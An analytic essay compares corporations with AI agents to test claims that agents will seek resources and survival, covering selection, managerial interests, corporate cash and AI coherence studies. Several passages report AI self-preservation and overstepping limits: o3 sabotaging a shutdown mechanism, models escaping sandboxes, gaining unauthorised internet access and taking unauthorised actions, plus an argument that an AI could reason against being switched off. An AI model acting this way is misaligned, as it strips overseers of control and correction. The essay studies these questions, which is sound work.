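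Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, formalise the predictive approach. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. One of their examples is from actor-critic algorithms, a family of machine-learning algorithms with two parts. The critic is trained to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part has the goal of getting reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

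A definition like this can easily apply to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything behaves like a rational agent that is equally happy with every outcome. Describing a brick this way leads to no false predictions, but no useful ones either. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it behaves differently under at least some changes in how the rest of the system works.

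Firms pass this test easily. If a government taxes sugar, drinks companies use less of it. But markets respond to changes too, and Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group we might intuitively see as an agent, even though its members have different objectives. So even if Jensen and Meckling are right that a firm is like a market, the firm could still be an agent in this sense.

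This sense of agency is too weak to support the argument from firms to AI. If we call Apple an agent because "Apple seeks money" predicts its behavior well, we can't cite its agency to explain why it seeks money. The prediction would be just as good if companies that didn't seek money had all gone bankrupt. On the interpretivist view, we can say that a firm wants money, but not that it wants money as a means to something else.

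### Whether AI agents are more unified

It would be unfair to hold firms to a standard of unity that AI agents don't meet either. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, tested this roughly by asking 14 scientists he knew. Four people listed 60 machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The second group was asked to judge how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

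One group rated the entities' intelligence and the other rated their coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, the entities rated more intelligent were generally rated less coherent. Models were also rated far less coherent than living creatures rated equally intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether corporations might in fact be smarter or more coherent than individual humans, because their internal rules direct many people toward one goal. That is close to French's idea, but the survey couldn't test it.

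The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It recorded the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds, who agreed fairly well about intelligence but very little about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein noted that a cleverer creature may seem incoherent only because we don't understand what it is trying to do. His wording also conflated different things, as a commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* later explained. For example, a thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but that doesn't mean that Google's parts work against each other. Another commenter there thought that Google's parts do work against each other, at least more than they used to, and that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more.

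By 2026 researchers had measurements of the models themselves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Hägele and colleagues divided AI models' errors into bias, which is giving the same wrong answer every time, and variance, which is giving different answers from one attempt to the next. They called variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", and measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety tests. Error-incoherence rose the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Longer answers were also more incoherent than shorter answers to the same question, though about as accurate, so the difficulty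 of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, or less so, on the hardest ones.

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can mislead. In an invented example, an old model has squared bias of 0.30 and variance of 0.10, and its successor has 0.01 and 0.03. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 75%, even though the successor has a tenth of the error and less variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises a similar objection, questioning why anyone should feel safer with a model whose variance is tiny and whose bias is even smaller. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that if such a model did pursue a wrong goal, it would at least not pursue the same one across time and across copies. Another conceded that "coherence" was a confusing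 word for what they had measured, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Most of their tests had right answers, so the results show how models fail at a set task but give little evidence about whether a model has stable goals of its own.

Other researchers have studied models' preferences by asking a model to choose between pairs of options and checking for cycles like that of Mary, Omar and Jane. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, the figure falls below 1% for the largest models. Those models only had to state their preferences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 20 models had to do the tasks they chose. Again, the more capable models had fewer cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026)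 reports similar results for financial choices, with transitivity (choosing A over C after choosing A over B and B over C) between 95.7% and 100%.

So capable models pass a test that our three owners fail, though imperfectly. Wang and colleagues found that which option came first strongly influenced several models, and in the financial experiments some models had the same bias when the options were nearly identical.

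A more searching test gives a less flattering result. Suppose a model has one ranking of the options and its choices differ only because of random noise. If it usually picks A over B and usually picks B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices:

$$p_{AC}\ge \max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}).$$

A committee can break this rule. Suppose we draw one of the three owners at random to make each decision. Expansion will beat a dividend two times in three, and a dividend will beat cash two times in three. If these choices came from one ranking with noise, expansion would beat cash at least two times in three. But only Mary prefers expansion to cash, so it wins one time in three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model tested broke the rule significantly often on every set of questions, which no single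 ranking with independent noise could explain. Several rankings fitted the choices better than one.

This is consistent with the low rate of cycles. A model might pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80%, and A over C 60%. Its usual choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but noise alone can't explain why it picks A over C only 60% of the time. On this evidence, a model resembles a coalition that happens to agree on most votes more than a sole owner who sometimes makes mistakes.

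It is also uncertain whether models become more unified as they improve. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether preferences carry over to new cases by varying statements in steps. If a model's values are coherent, a statement should win more of its comparisons with each step up. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% on this measure, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Larger models had looked more coherent in *Utility Engineering*, so the answer seems to depend on the test. All of these tests use short choices, which can't show whether an agent would keep to one goal over weeks of work.

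### How many agents there are

With AI, it is not even obvious which entity we should test for unity. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that sets out to fix a slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and deploys many cheap ones, and the household ends up illegally using a defence contractor's network. This might be the work of one agent or of dozens.

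Arbel and colleagues suggest counting agents by their goals, so that AI systems that act together on one coherent set of goals belong to the same agent. Their example is identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. If each is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one may not deter either, and it makes sense to treat them as a single agent. Copies of a model could resemble the twins in either case. Each copy's goal might be that the user gets helped, no matter which copy does it, or that it does the helping itself, just as someone whose ambition is to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it.

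What self-preservation would mean for an AI depends on whether its copies share goals. If they do, shutting one down is a small loss, as Bostrom pointed out, but if each copy has its own goals, ending a conversation ends an agent. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held the only copy of them, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. Being told they would never run again may also have led the models to imitate stories in which machines fight for their lives.

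When separate AI agents work together, they face the same problems as a board. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), language-model agents that discussed moral dilemmas in groups of three made more utilitarian judgments than models working alone, meaning that they were more willing to harm one person for a greater total benefit. A group of well-behaved agents will therefore not necessarily behave well. Arbel and colleagues hope to impose some unity by law, through corporations that AIs would run and humans would own. This is a slightly odd remedy, given the disunity Cyert and March found within corporations, but Arbel and colleagues expect that AIs in control of such a corporation would share power only with others that had the same goals.

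### How much unity a sub-goal needs

Mary, Omar and Jane disagree about what to do with their company's cash, but all three would vote to accept another million pounds. Mary could build a bigger factory, Omar could have a bigger dividend, and Jane could hold more cash. A group can therefore want more resources without sharing a final goal, as long as each member would benefit and the group can act on their votes. Cyert and March's work suggests that a divided coalition may want money more than a united one, since spare resources let managers satisfy everybody without settling the argument.

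However, a company usually has to give something up to get more money. If the company could double its cash by paying no dividends for five years, Omar would have a reason to object, and he could try to undo the plan at every annual meeting. A plan with a 90% chance of surviving each meeting has a 59% chance of surviving all five. Similarly, an AI agent with a 99% chance of staying on course at each step would complete a hundred-step plan only 37% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its lapses. An agent therefore needs more unity to reach a sub-goal when the route is longer or requires it to give up more.

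A coalition can agree on money more easily than on survival. Employees and managers usually want their company to continue, but shareholders may do better if it closes and sells its assets. Goal preservation is even harder to agree on, because a coalition that has never settled on a goal has nothing definite to preserve. Bostrom and Omohundro both list it as a convergent sub-goal, but it is the one that people who compare corporations with AI agents rarely mention.

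An AI's lack of unity is only partly reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein observed that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If ability rose from 10 to 100 while that fraction fell from 0.8 to 0.4, effective ability would still rise from 8 to 40. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argues that we should ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. This is right for some dangers. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that competing AI agents, each acting rationally, may quickly use up a shared resource, which requires no common plan. But a bid for permanent control over humanity would presumably take many steps and meet determined opposition. Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore requires far more unity than the ordinary accumulation of money.

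## Planning, selection and managers' interests as rival explanations

A company may accumulate money without a plan. If a garden-furniture company keeps most of its profit instead of paying it to shareholders, its directors may have worked out that it will need the money for a new factory. Or its chief executive may want to run a bigger company because bigger companies pay their chief executives more. Or the company may have always kept its profit, for no reason that anyone remembers, and still exist because companies with other habits shrank or closed.

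The last of these explanations is selection, in which things with a certain trait survive or grow more than others, whether or not anyone intends it. Firms are most useful as a guide to AI agents if planning is the main reason they save.

### Survival without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) tried to do economics without assuming that firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible results, so a manager can't pick the one that will turn out most profitable. But some firms do make profits and survive, whether through skill or luck, while those that keep making losses disappear.

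Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. If the petrol then moved to another road, different travellers would be able to keep going, even though no one had changed course.

A firm's long survival isn't proof of foresight either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. They toss once a second for eight hours a day. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand, if the players left the game to their heirs. Some firms could likewise last a century by luck if enough started out, so we should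 ask how many did before we credit a survivor with wisdom.

Kuipers applies the idea to corporations, which he says can starve or be eaten by other corporations. He thinks this "naturally leads to a survival drive" and leaves us with corporations that concentrate on accumulating and protecting wealth. He also says that corporations make plans, so he isn't offering selection as a replacement for planning. In a footnote, he adds that an important survival goal for a corporation is to convince shareholders to leave their money in it, because a mass sale of shares would threaten its existence. The footnote is only partly right, because dividends take money out of a company but selling shares to another investor doesn't. A mass sale could still hurt the company by lowering its share price, which can make it harder to raise new money.

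### Who ends up with the capital

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of dividend could matter. Two groups of firms start with equal capital, and all of them earn 10% a year on it. The savers retain 80% of their profit and the payers retain 20%, so the savers' capital grows by 8% a year and the payers' by 2%. After 50 years, the savers' share of all the capital is

$$\frac{1.08^{50}}{1.08^{50}+1.02^{50}}\approx\frac{46.9}{46.9+2.7}\approx 95\%.$$

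Meanwhile, the share of all profit that firms retain has risen from 50% to about 77%. No firm has changed its policy or aimed at this result, though someone who saw only the totals might conclude that firms had learned the value of saving. Alchian makes a similar point about wages. Even if every employer truthfully told a survey that higher wages don't affect how many people he hires, the industry could still come to use less labour, because firms that already used little of it would have lower costs and be more likely to survive.

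But the 95% depends on the assumption that the payers' shareholders spend their dividends, which are 8% of their firms' capital every year. If the shareholders of both groups instead put all their dividends into new firms with the same policy as the old ones, both groups grow by 10% a year and the savers' share stays at half. If they split their dividends evenly between the two groups, the savers have about 77% after 50 years and can't pass 80%.

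Returns also diminish. A furniture company that keeps opening factories will eventually run short of customers. Once the savers earn only 2.5% on their capital, retaining 80% of profit adds 2% a year, and payers who still earn 10% keep pace with them. New firms also limit the savers' share. If they bring in capital equal to 5% of the existing total each year, split evenly between savers and payers, the savers' share levels off at about 73%, even if shareholders spend all their dividends.

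The calculation also assumes that firms keep the same policies for 50 years. But a new chief executive can quickly change a firm's dividend policy, whereas an animal can't change its genes. Selection may well partly explain why firms that save hold so much capital, but it is probably too weak to make planning irrelevant.

### Managers who plan for themselves

Managers plan, but their plans may not serve the firm's goals. Kuipers notes that the American court cases on hostile takeovers reflect a worry that directors might act in their own interest instead of the corporation's. When a board turns down a good offer, its members keep their seats and the corporation stays independent, which from outside looks like a corporation trying to survive. Michael Jensen had a related worry about what managers do with spare cash.

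One way to tell the difference is to change what the managers stand to gain. Suppose the furniture company promises its chief executive £20 million if another company buys it. The promise should make her much easier to persuade if she was resisting a takeover to protect her job, but it doesn't weaken her reason for resisting if she objected because the buyer would close the workshops and abandon the company's goals.

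### Copying

Firms may also be alike because they copy each other. As a young academic, the sociologist Walter Powell used to see colourfully dressed students change into business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. He and Paul DiMaggio wondered why organisations become so uniform. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), they distinguished coercive, mimetic and normative pressures.

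The furniture company could feel all of these pressures. Its bank may insist on a minimum cash reserve, which is coercive pressure. If its directors don't know how much more to hold, they may copy a larger rival, which is mimetic pressure. Normative pressure comes from the professions, and the company's finance director probably learned the same rules of thumb as other finance directors. DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy.

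Alchian's theory also includes copying, but there it works through the market. Managers who don't know what will succeed copy what successful firms do, including the usual markup and the "proper" amount of advertising. Some copy badly and stumble on something better, which others then copy.

Firms provide less evidence when they copy each other. If a hundred companies hold large reserves because they all took the idea from one successful company, they are closer to one example than a hundred. Similarly, an oil company and a toymaker that hired the same consultants are a poor test of Bostrom's thesis, because any sub-goals they share may come from the consultants' advice.

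### What firms should do in a new situation

These explanations fit firms' past behaviour about equally well, so we need a case where their predictions differ. Suppose a government announces that from next year, factories must own a permit for every tonne of waste they discharge, and that it will issue only a fixed number of permits. No firm has ever made money by owning such a permit.

| Explanation | What firms should do about the permits |
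|---|---|
| Planning | Buy early if permits are likely to become scarce and useful |
| Selection | Carry on as before, while any that happen to own permits grow |
| Managers' interests | Buy if it helps the managers, even at the shareholders' expense |
| Copying | Wait until a respected firm buys, then follow |

Only planning gives us reason to expect firms to adopt a strategy that has never been rewarded. A firm that plans can act on news that the source of something it needs is about to change, before it runs short. Selection can keep a strategy once some firm has tried it, and a firm might buy permits by accident, but selection gives us no reason to expect many firms to buy them at the right moment.

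If firms rush to buy permits on the first day, somebody is planning, but the plan could be meant to benefit the firm or to increase a manager's bonus. To find out which, we would need a case where the two aims conflict, such as the £20 million for the chief executive.

Real firms prepare for things that haven't happened yet, and Alchian explicitly denied that his theory ruled out purposeful behaviour. The dispute is about how much of the similarity among firms comes from such behaviour. Economists also disagree about the lesson of Alchian's paper. According to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), evolutionary economists admire it for reviving their approach, while more orthodox economists see it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, describe how both lessons can be drawn from it.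 On their account, firms can't really maximise profit, but economists may still model them usefully because markets keep the ones that fit.

That is enough for many purposes in economics, but not for an inference to AI.

### Training as selection

The planning explanation applies most directly to AI agents, since they can plan too. Managers' private interests have no obvious equivalent in a single AI agent, which has no chief executive with personal financial interests. Copying may apply quite well, since language models learn from a lot of text about people and firms that want money.

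Selection is less straightforward. Kuipers contrasts corporations with robots, which people design and which "may or may not have a survival drive". Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that machines will compete "in Darwinian fashion" for resources and survival, as corporations do. It argues that the first superintelligent machines will be expensive to run and so will have to earn enough to cover their costs. The essay's outlook is optimistic. It calls corporations "sociopaths" but points out that they mostly obey the law and sell people useful things, and it expects machines in the same market to do the same.

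This is reassuring only as long as useful and lawful behaviour is profitable. The essay predicts that governments will own the first such machines and presents this as a danger, because governments make their own laws and don't compete by selling anything. Kuipers hoped that selection would eventually favour responsible corporations, but warned that learning by evolution is slow and painful.

AI models already go through a kind of selection when developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores its attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. As in Alchian's market, the process can strengthen only behaviour the model has tried, and it rewards lucky successes as much as clever ones.

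But training doesn't usually reward what markets reward. A firm with no revenue will close, whereas a model can get full marks for finishing a task and then doing nothing. Training will favour gathering money or staying switched on only if doing so improves the score. Stross's explanation of why every corporation needs revenue therefore doesn't apply to a model in training.

Selection can still produce planners. Natural selection produced people who can understand why a pension is a good idea, though it never rewarded anyone for paying into one. Training might do something similar, because planning helps with many tasks. If a model learned only a habit of collecting coins in a training game, we have little reason to expect it to seek money in a real job. But a model that learned to work out what would help with a task might seek money, passwords or computing power in a situation quite unlike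 the game.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. Training can't have rewarded them for using flaws that were unknown at the time, though it presumably rewarded them for finding similar ones. So the agents could find new means to an end. But OpenAI had told them to escape, so the exercise is poor evidence that they would seek access for the sake of some other goal.

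The incident that led to the exercise is more relevant. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. If it did so because access would help with its task, it was pursuing a convergent sub-goal. But we would need to know what its training had rewarded to tell whether it acted for that reason or out of habit.

### The AI developers as a hard case

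The companies that build these models are firms too, so their behaviour also tests these explanations. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its commitment to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company would no longer pause if it believed it had no lead over its competitors. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

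Taken at face value, this is planning, because the company says it wants AI to be safe and treats its position in the race as a means to that end. An AI agent that cared about safety could argue the same way against letting anyone switch it off.

Anthropic's reasoning took account of selection, but only as a forecast, since no rival had put the company out of business. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Alchian's travellers discover that they are on the wrong road when they run out of petrol, whereas Anthropic was trying to foresee that kind of failure and avoid it.

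However, the company's explanation is weak evidence of its motives, because executives who simply wanted to run a large company or own valuable shares in one could have given the same reason.

The training pauses of the next few months are hard to explain if competitive position came before everything else. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after the model got onto the internet, and resumed on 1 October. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions.

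These pauses are compatible with the February policy, because Anthropic had given up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did but could still choose to pause. They are also compatible with a strong interest in competing. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said its September pause had hurt its competitive position. But in Alchian's theory, success depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors, and when two leaders both stop for a few weeks, neither gains as much on the other as it would by carrying on alone. Each pause also followed an incident that could have frightened customers and regulators, so a company that cared only about its own survival might have paused too, and so might managers who wanted to avoid blame for the next incident.

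In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. This is harder to explain in the same way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. All this happened less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading publicly, when its managers had new investors to please.

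The sacrifice had limits. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

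A more cynical explanation is that caution is profitable. When Amodei called for stricter regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to say that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. If they are right, Anthropic may have accepted the November delay because it expected to profit later. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, but one morning's share price is very weak evidence either way.

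*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a way for caution to spread even if it costs money. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have told them. This resembles DiMaggio and Powell's account, in which a profession's shared standards make employers more alike. But this is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and the results have been mixed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, when Anthropic changed its policy in February, it said it had hoped other companies would introduce similar ones, and that some parts of its plan had worked and others had not.

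A better test would be a long pause during which a rival overtook the pausing company. If the company still held back, we could be fairly confident that it valued something more than its place in the race. The pauses in 2026 were too short to provide this test, and far too short for selection to have had much effect. OpenAI now wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't lose ground to others. Without such standards or something similar, careless developers could outgrow careful ones over a decade, and the industry would become more careless on average even if no company became less careful.

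## Capital and survival

Every year, a company's directors decide how much profit to keep and how much to pay to shareholders. If the pursuit of resources is as widespread as Omohundro and Bostrom expected, companies in every industry should keep much of their profit and fight hard to survive. American companies do both to some extent, but they also pay enormous sums to their shareholders, and many disappear by agreeing to be bought.

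### The rise in corporate cash

In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (2009), the economists Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz found that the average American industrial firm held 10.5% of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2% in 2006. Cash here includes short-term investments that a firm can sell quickly. By 2006 the average firm could have paid off all its debts at once.

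The average rose further during the pandemic, passing 30% in 2021 among public companies outside finance and utilities, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Cash Accumulation During the COVID-19 Pandemic, Accessible Data* (2025). The median, which had stayed at about 12% since the financial crisis, passed 20%. These figures give a small drug developer, which may own little except cash, the same weight as Walmart. The St. Louis Fed's *Financing R&D Spending* (2026) weights companies by their assets instead, and its average still rose by 9.1 percentage points between 1990 and 2010, so large companies were saving more too.

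American corporations outside finance held about $2.5 trillion in liquid assets in 2006 and $7.9 trillion in 2024, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Liquid Assets (Broad Measure), Level*. Prices rose by a little over half in that time, so the real value roughly doubled. Mauboussin and Callahan (2025), writing for Morgan Stanley, estimate that public companies outside finance held nearly $2.5 trillion in cash at the end of 2024. Their figure is lower because it leaves out private companies and counts fewer kinds of asset.

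Bates, Kahle and Stulz thought firms mostly had sensible reasons for saving. The firms' income had become riskier, and they were spending more on research, which is hard to borrow for because it provides little collateral. Most of the rise in cash holdings came from firms that paid no dividends. If every firm wanted as much cash as it could get, we would expect the rise to be more even across firms.

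The pandemic figures fit this explanation fairly well. Companies that find it hard to raise money increased their cash by more than other companies, and were still adding to it in 2021, when the others had begun to spend theirs. Cash is more useful to a company that can't borrow in an emergency. The main exception was in the hardest-hit industries, such as airlines and hotels, where at first the companies that found it hard to raise money saved less than the rest, presumably because they had so little coming in.

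In *Are Firms Hoarding Cash Post-Pandemic?*, Dilts Stedman, Marsh and An (2024) tested the claim that companies were accumulating more cash than they could use. They found that investment opportunities and profitability best explained which firms held the most cash, followed by precaution.

Companies have since spent some of the money. Between 2020 and 2024, the St. Louis Fed's weighted average fell by 3.4 percentage points and the 90th percentile fell by 14.9, while spending on research rose. The economists who compiled the figures think this is consistent with companies having saved partly to pay for future innovation. A company that hoards cash for its own sake can hold as much as one that saves for a purpose, but only the second will spend it when a worthwhile investment appears. However, a technology company that spends its cash on data centres still has those resources in another form.

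### Managers with money to spare

A company can also pile up resources because its managers like running something big. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen 1986) sets out this worry. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying for every project that earns at least its cost of capital, which is roughly what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Jensen thought this money should go to the shareholders.

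Managers have several reasons to keep cash in the company. Their power grows with the resources they control, and their pay tends to grow with sales. A growing company also has more senior jobs for middle managers who hope for promotion. And a company that pays for its own projects doesn't have to ask investors for money and answer their questions.

Jensen cites a study of 12 large companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were trying to maximise "corporate wealth" rather than the value of the firm. He meant the purchasing power that management could use for its strategic purposes. This is close to what Bostrom meant by resources, since purchasing power is useful whatever the strategy is.

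Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices had risen tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. But people were using less oil, so the industry needed to shrink. Its managers kept exploring for oil, and the estimates Jensen quotes of what they got back range from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar spent. They also bought companies they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

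This is some of the best evidence that people who run organisations want more resources than they have a definite use for. But on Jensen's account, the managers wanted the resources for themselves, and this left the company's owners poorer. It is therefore weak evidence about an AI agent that seeks money to further its assigned goal.

Bates, Kahle and Stulz found no consistent evidence that this conflict between managers and shareholders had contributed to the rise in cash. That doesn't refute Jensen, because a manager who wants a bigger company won't leave money in the bank if he can buy a retailer with it. His influence should show up more in bad acquisitions than in large cash balances.

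Jensen proposed debt as a remedy. If a company borrows heavily and uses the loan to buy back its own shares, its managers have to pay out future cash as interest, because the lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if they don't. Takeovers had a similar effect. Phillips and Unocal cut spending and returned billions of dollars to shareholders after bidders threatened them. In these cases the two sub-goals conflicted, and the managers gave up resources to keep their companies in existence.

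### Where a company stops

Most large companies pay out cash without being threatened. S&P Global reports that the companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, paid a record $664.9 billion in dividends in the 12 months to September 2025. They spent about another $1.02 trillion on buybacks, which are purchases of their own shares from willing sellers. The total, $1.685 trillion, is about two-thirds of Mauboussin and Callahan's estimate of all the cash that public companies held, although the index also includes banks. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* notes that companies in the "distribution phase" of their lives, when they pay money out, dominate the stock market by value and by earnings.

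An example shows why a company that cares only about profit would do this. It has $300 million and three possible projects, each costing $100 million. The projects would return 12%, 8% and 5% a year, and the owners can earn 7% elsewhere at the same risk.

| Use of the $300 million | Owners' yearly return |
|---|---|
| All three projects | $12m + $8m + $5m = $25m |
| Best two projects, $100m paid out | $12m + $8m + $7m = $27m |
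| Best project only, $200m paid out | $12m + $7m + $7m = $26m |

The company should keep $200 million and pay out $100 million. In general, it should invest until its next project would earn less than the owners could earn on the money elsewhere. The $100 million it pays out is what Jensen calls free cash flow. Managers who want a bigger company will build the third project anyway, which will cost the owners $2 million a year.

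Real companies also keep money for emergencies. If the owners could earn 7% elsewhere, leaving $20 million of the company's money in a bank at 4% would cost them $600,000 a year. That would be worth doing if it saved them more than that on average, for example by sparing the company from having to sell a factory in a bad year. But the company would be less likely to need a second $20 million than the first, so there is also a limit to how much is worth keeping in reserve.

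Payouts don't show that anybody has had enough money. The owners of the company in the example invest their $100 million elsewhere and become richer. The company stops growing because its purpose is to make money for other people who can also use the money themselves. When it hands over cash, it is using the cash for its intended purpose, not abandoning a sub-goal.

### Agents with no owner

The same $300 million and three projects could instead go to an AI agent that has no owner and wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, no matter when they are made. It too would reject the project that returns 5% if it could get 7% in the stock market. But it would buy the shares itself, because it doesn't count anyone else's wealth as success and so has no reason to pay anything out.

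The agent would have to spend the money on paperclips eventually, but not soon. A dollar invested at 7% a year grows to $1.97 in ten years, so by waiting that long the agent could make nearly twice as many paperclips, if their price stayed the same. It could then apply the same reasoning again. It should start spending only when it can no longer expect its money to grow.

One thing that could end the waiting is danger. If the agent had a 10% chance each year of losing everything, a dollar saved for a year would be worth

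$$1.07\times 0.90\approx 0.96$$

dollars on average, and it would do better to make paperclips now. So saving suits an agent that expects to last, and an agent that is saving has more to gain from making itself safer.

An agent with a modest goal could stop much earlier. An agent whose only task is to book a flight to Lisbon for less than £150 may be 99.9% sure that it has succeeded once it has the confirmation. More money might let it check again, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, but further checking could add at most 0.1 percentage points. If the agent cares even slightly about anything that checking would harm, such as its customer's patience, it should stop. Unlimited accumulation therefore requires either a goal that more resources will always advance or an agent that cares only about becoming slightly more certain.

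An endowed foundation is the human organisation closest to an agent with no owner. It has no shareholders, and a goal like "improve public health" has no natural end. In 1969, the US Congress began requiring private foundations to distribute a minimum amount each year, now about 5% of their assets, partly because some were building up wealth and giving little away, as the paperclip example would lead us to expect. But Atlantic Philanthropies, which also had an open-ended goal and no owner, gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. Its founder, the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, had set an end date because he wanted the money to do good in his lifetime.

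Today's AI agents have something like owners, since the money they handle belongs to their developers or customers. Oil companies also had owners, but their managers kept the money until lenders or takeover bidders forced them to return it.

### How companies die

Companies don't last long on the stock market. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009, and estimates that half of any group of them would be gone in about ten years (7 to 12, depending on how one treats companies that were still going when the records ended). According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), only 19 of 1,513 British companies survived for 70 years after 1948, which implies a half-life of about 11 years if the risk of disappearing was the same every year.

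This is less odd than it first seems for organisations that supposedly seek survival. Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales under its own name, most often because another company had bought it or merged with it.

| Cause of "death" | Share |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| Left the stock exchange's lists | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
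| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Privatisation and minor categories | 4.0% |

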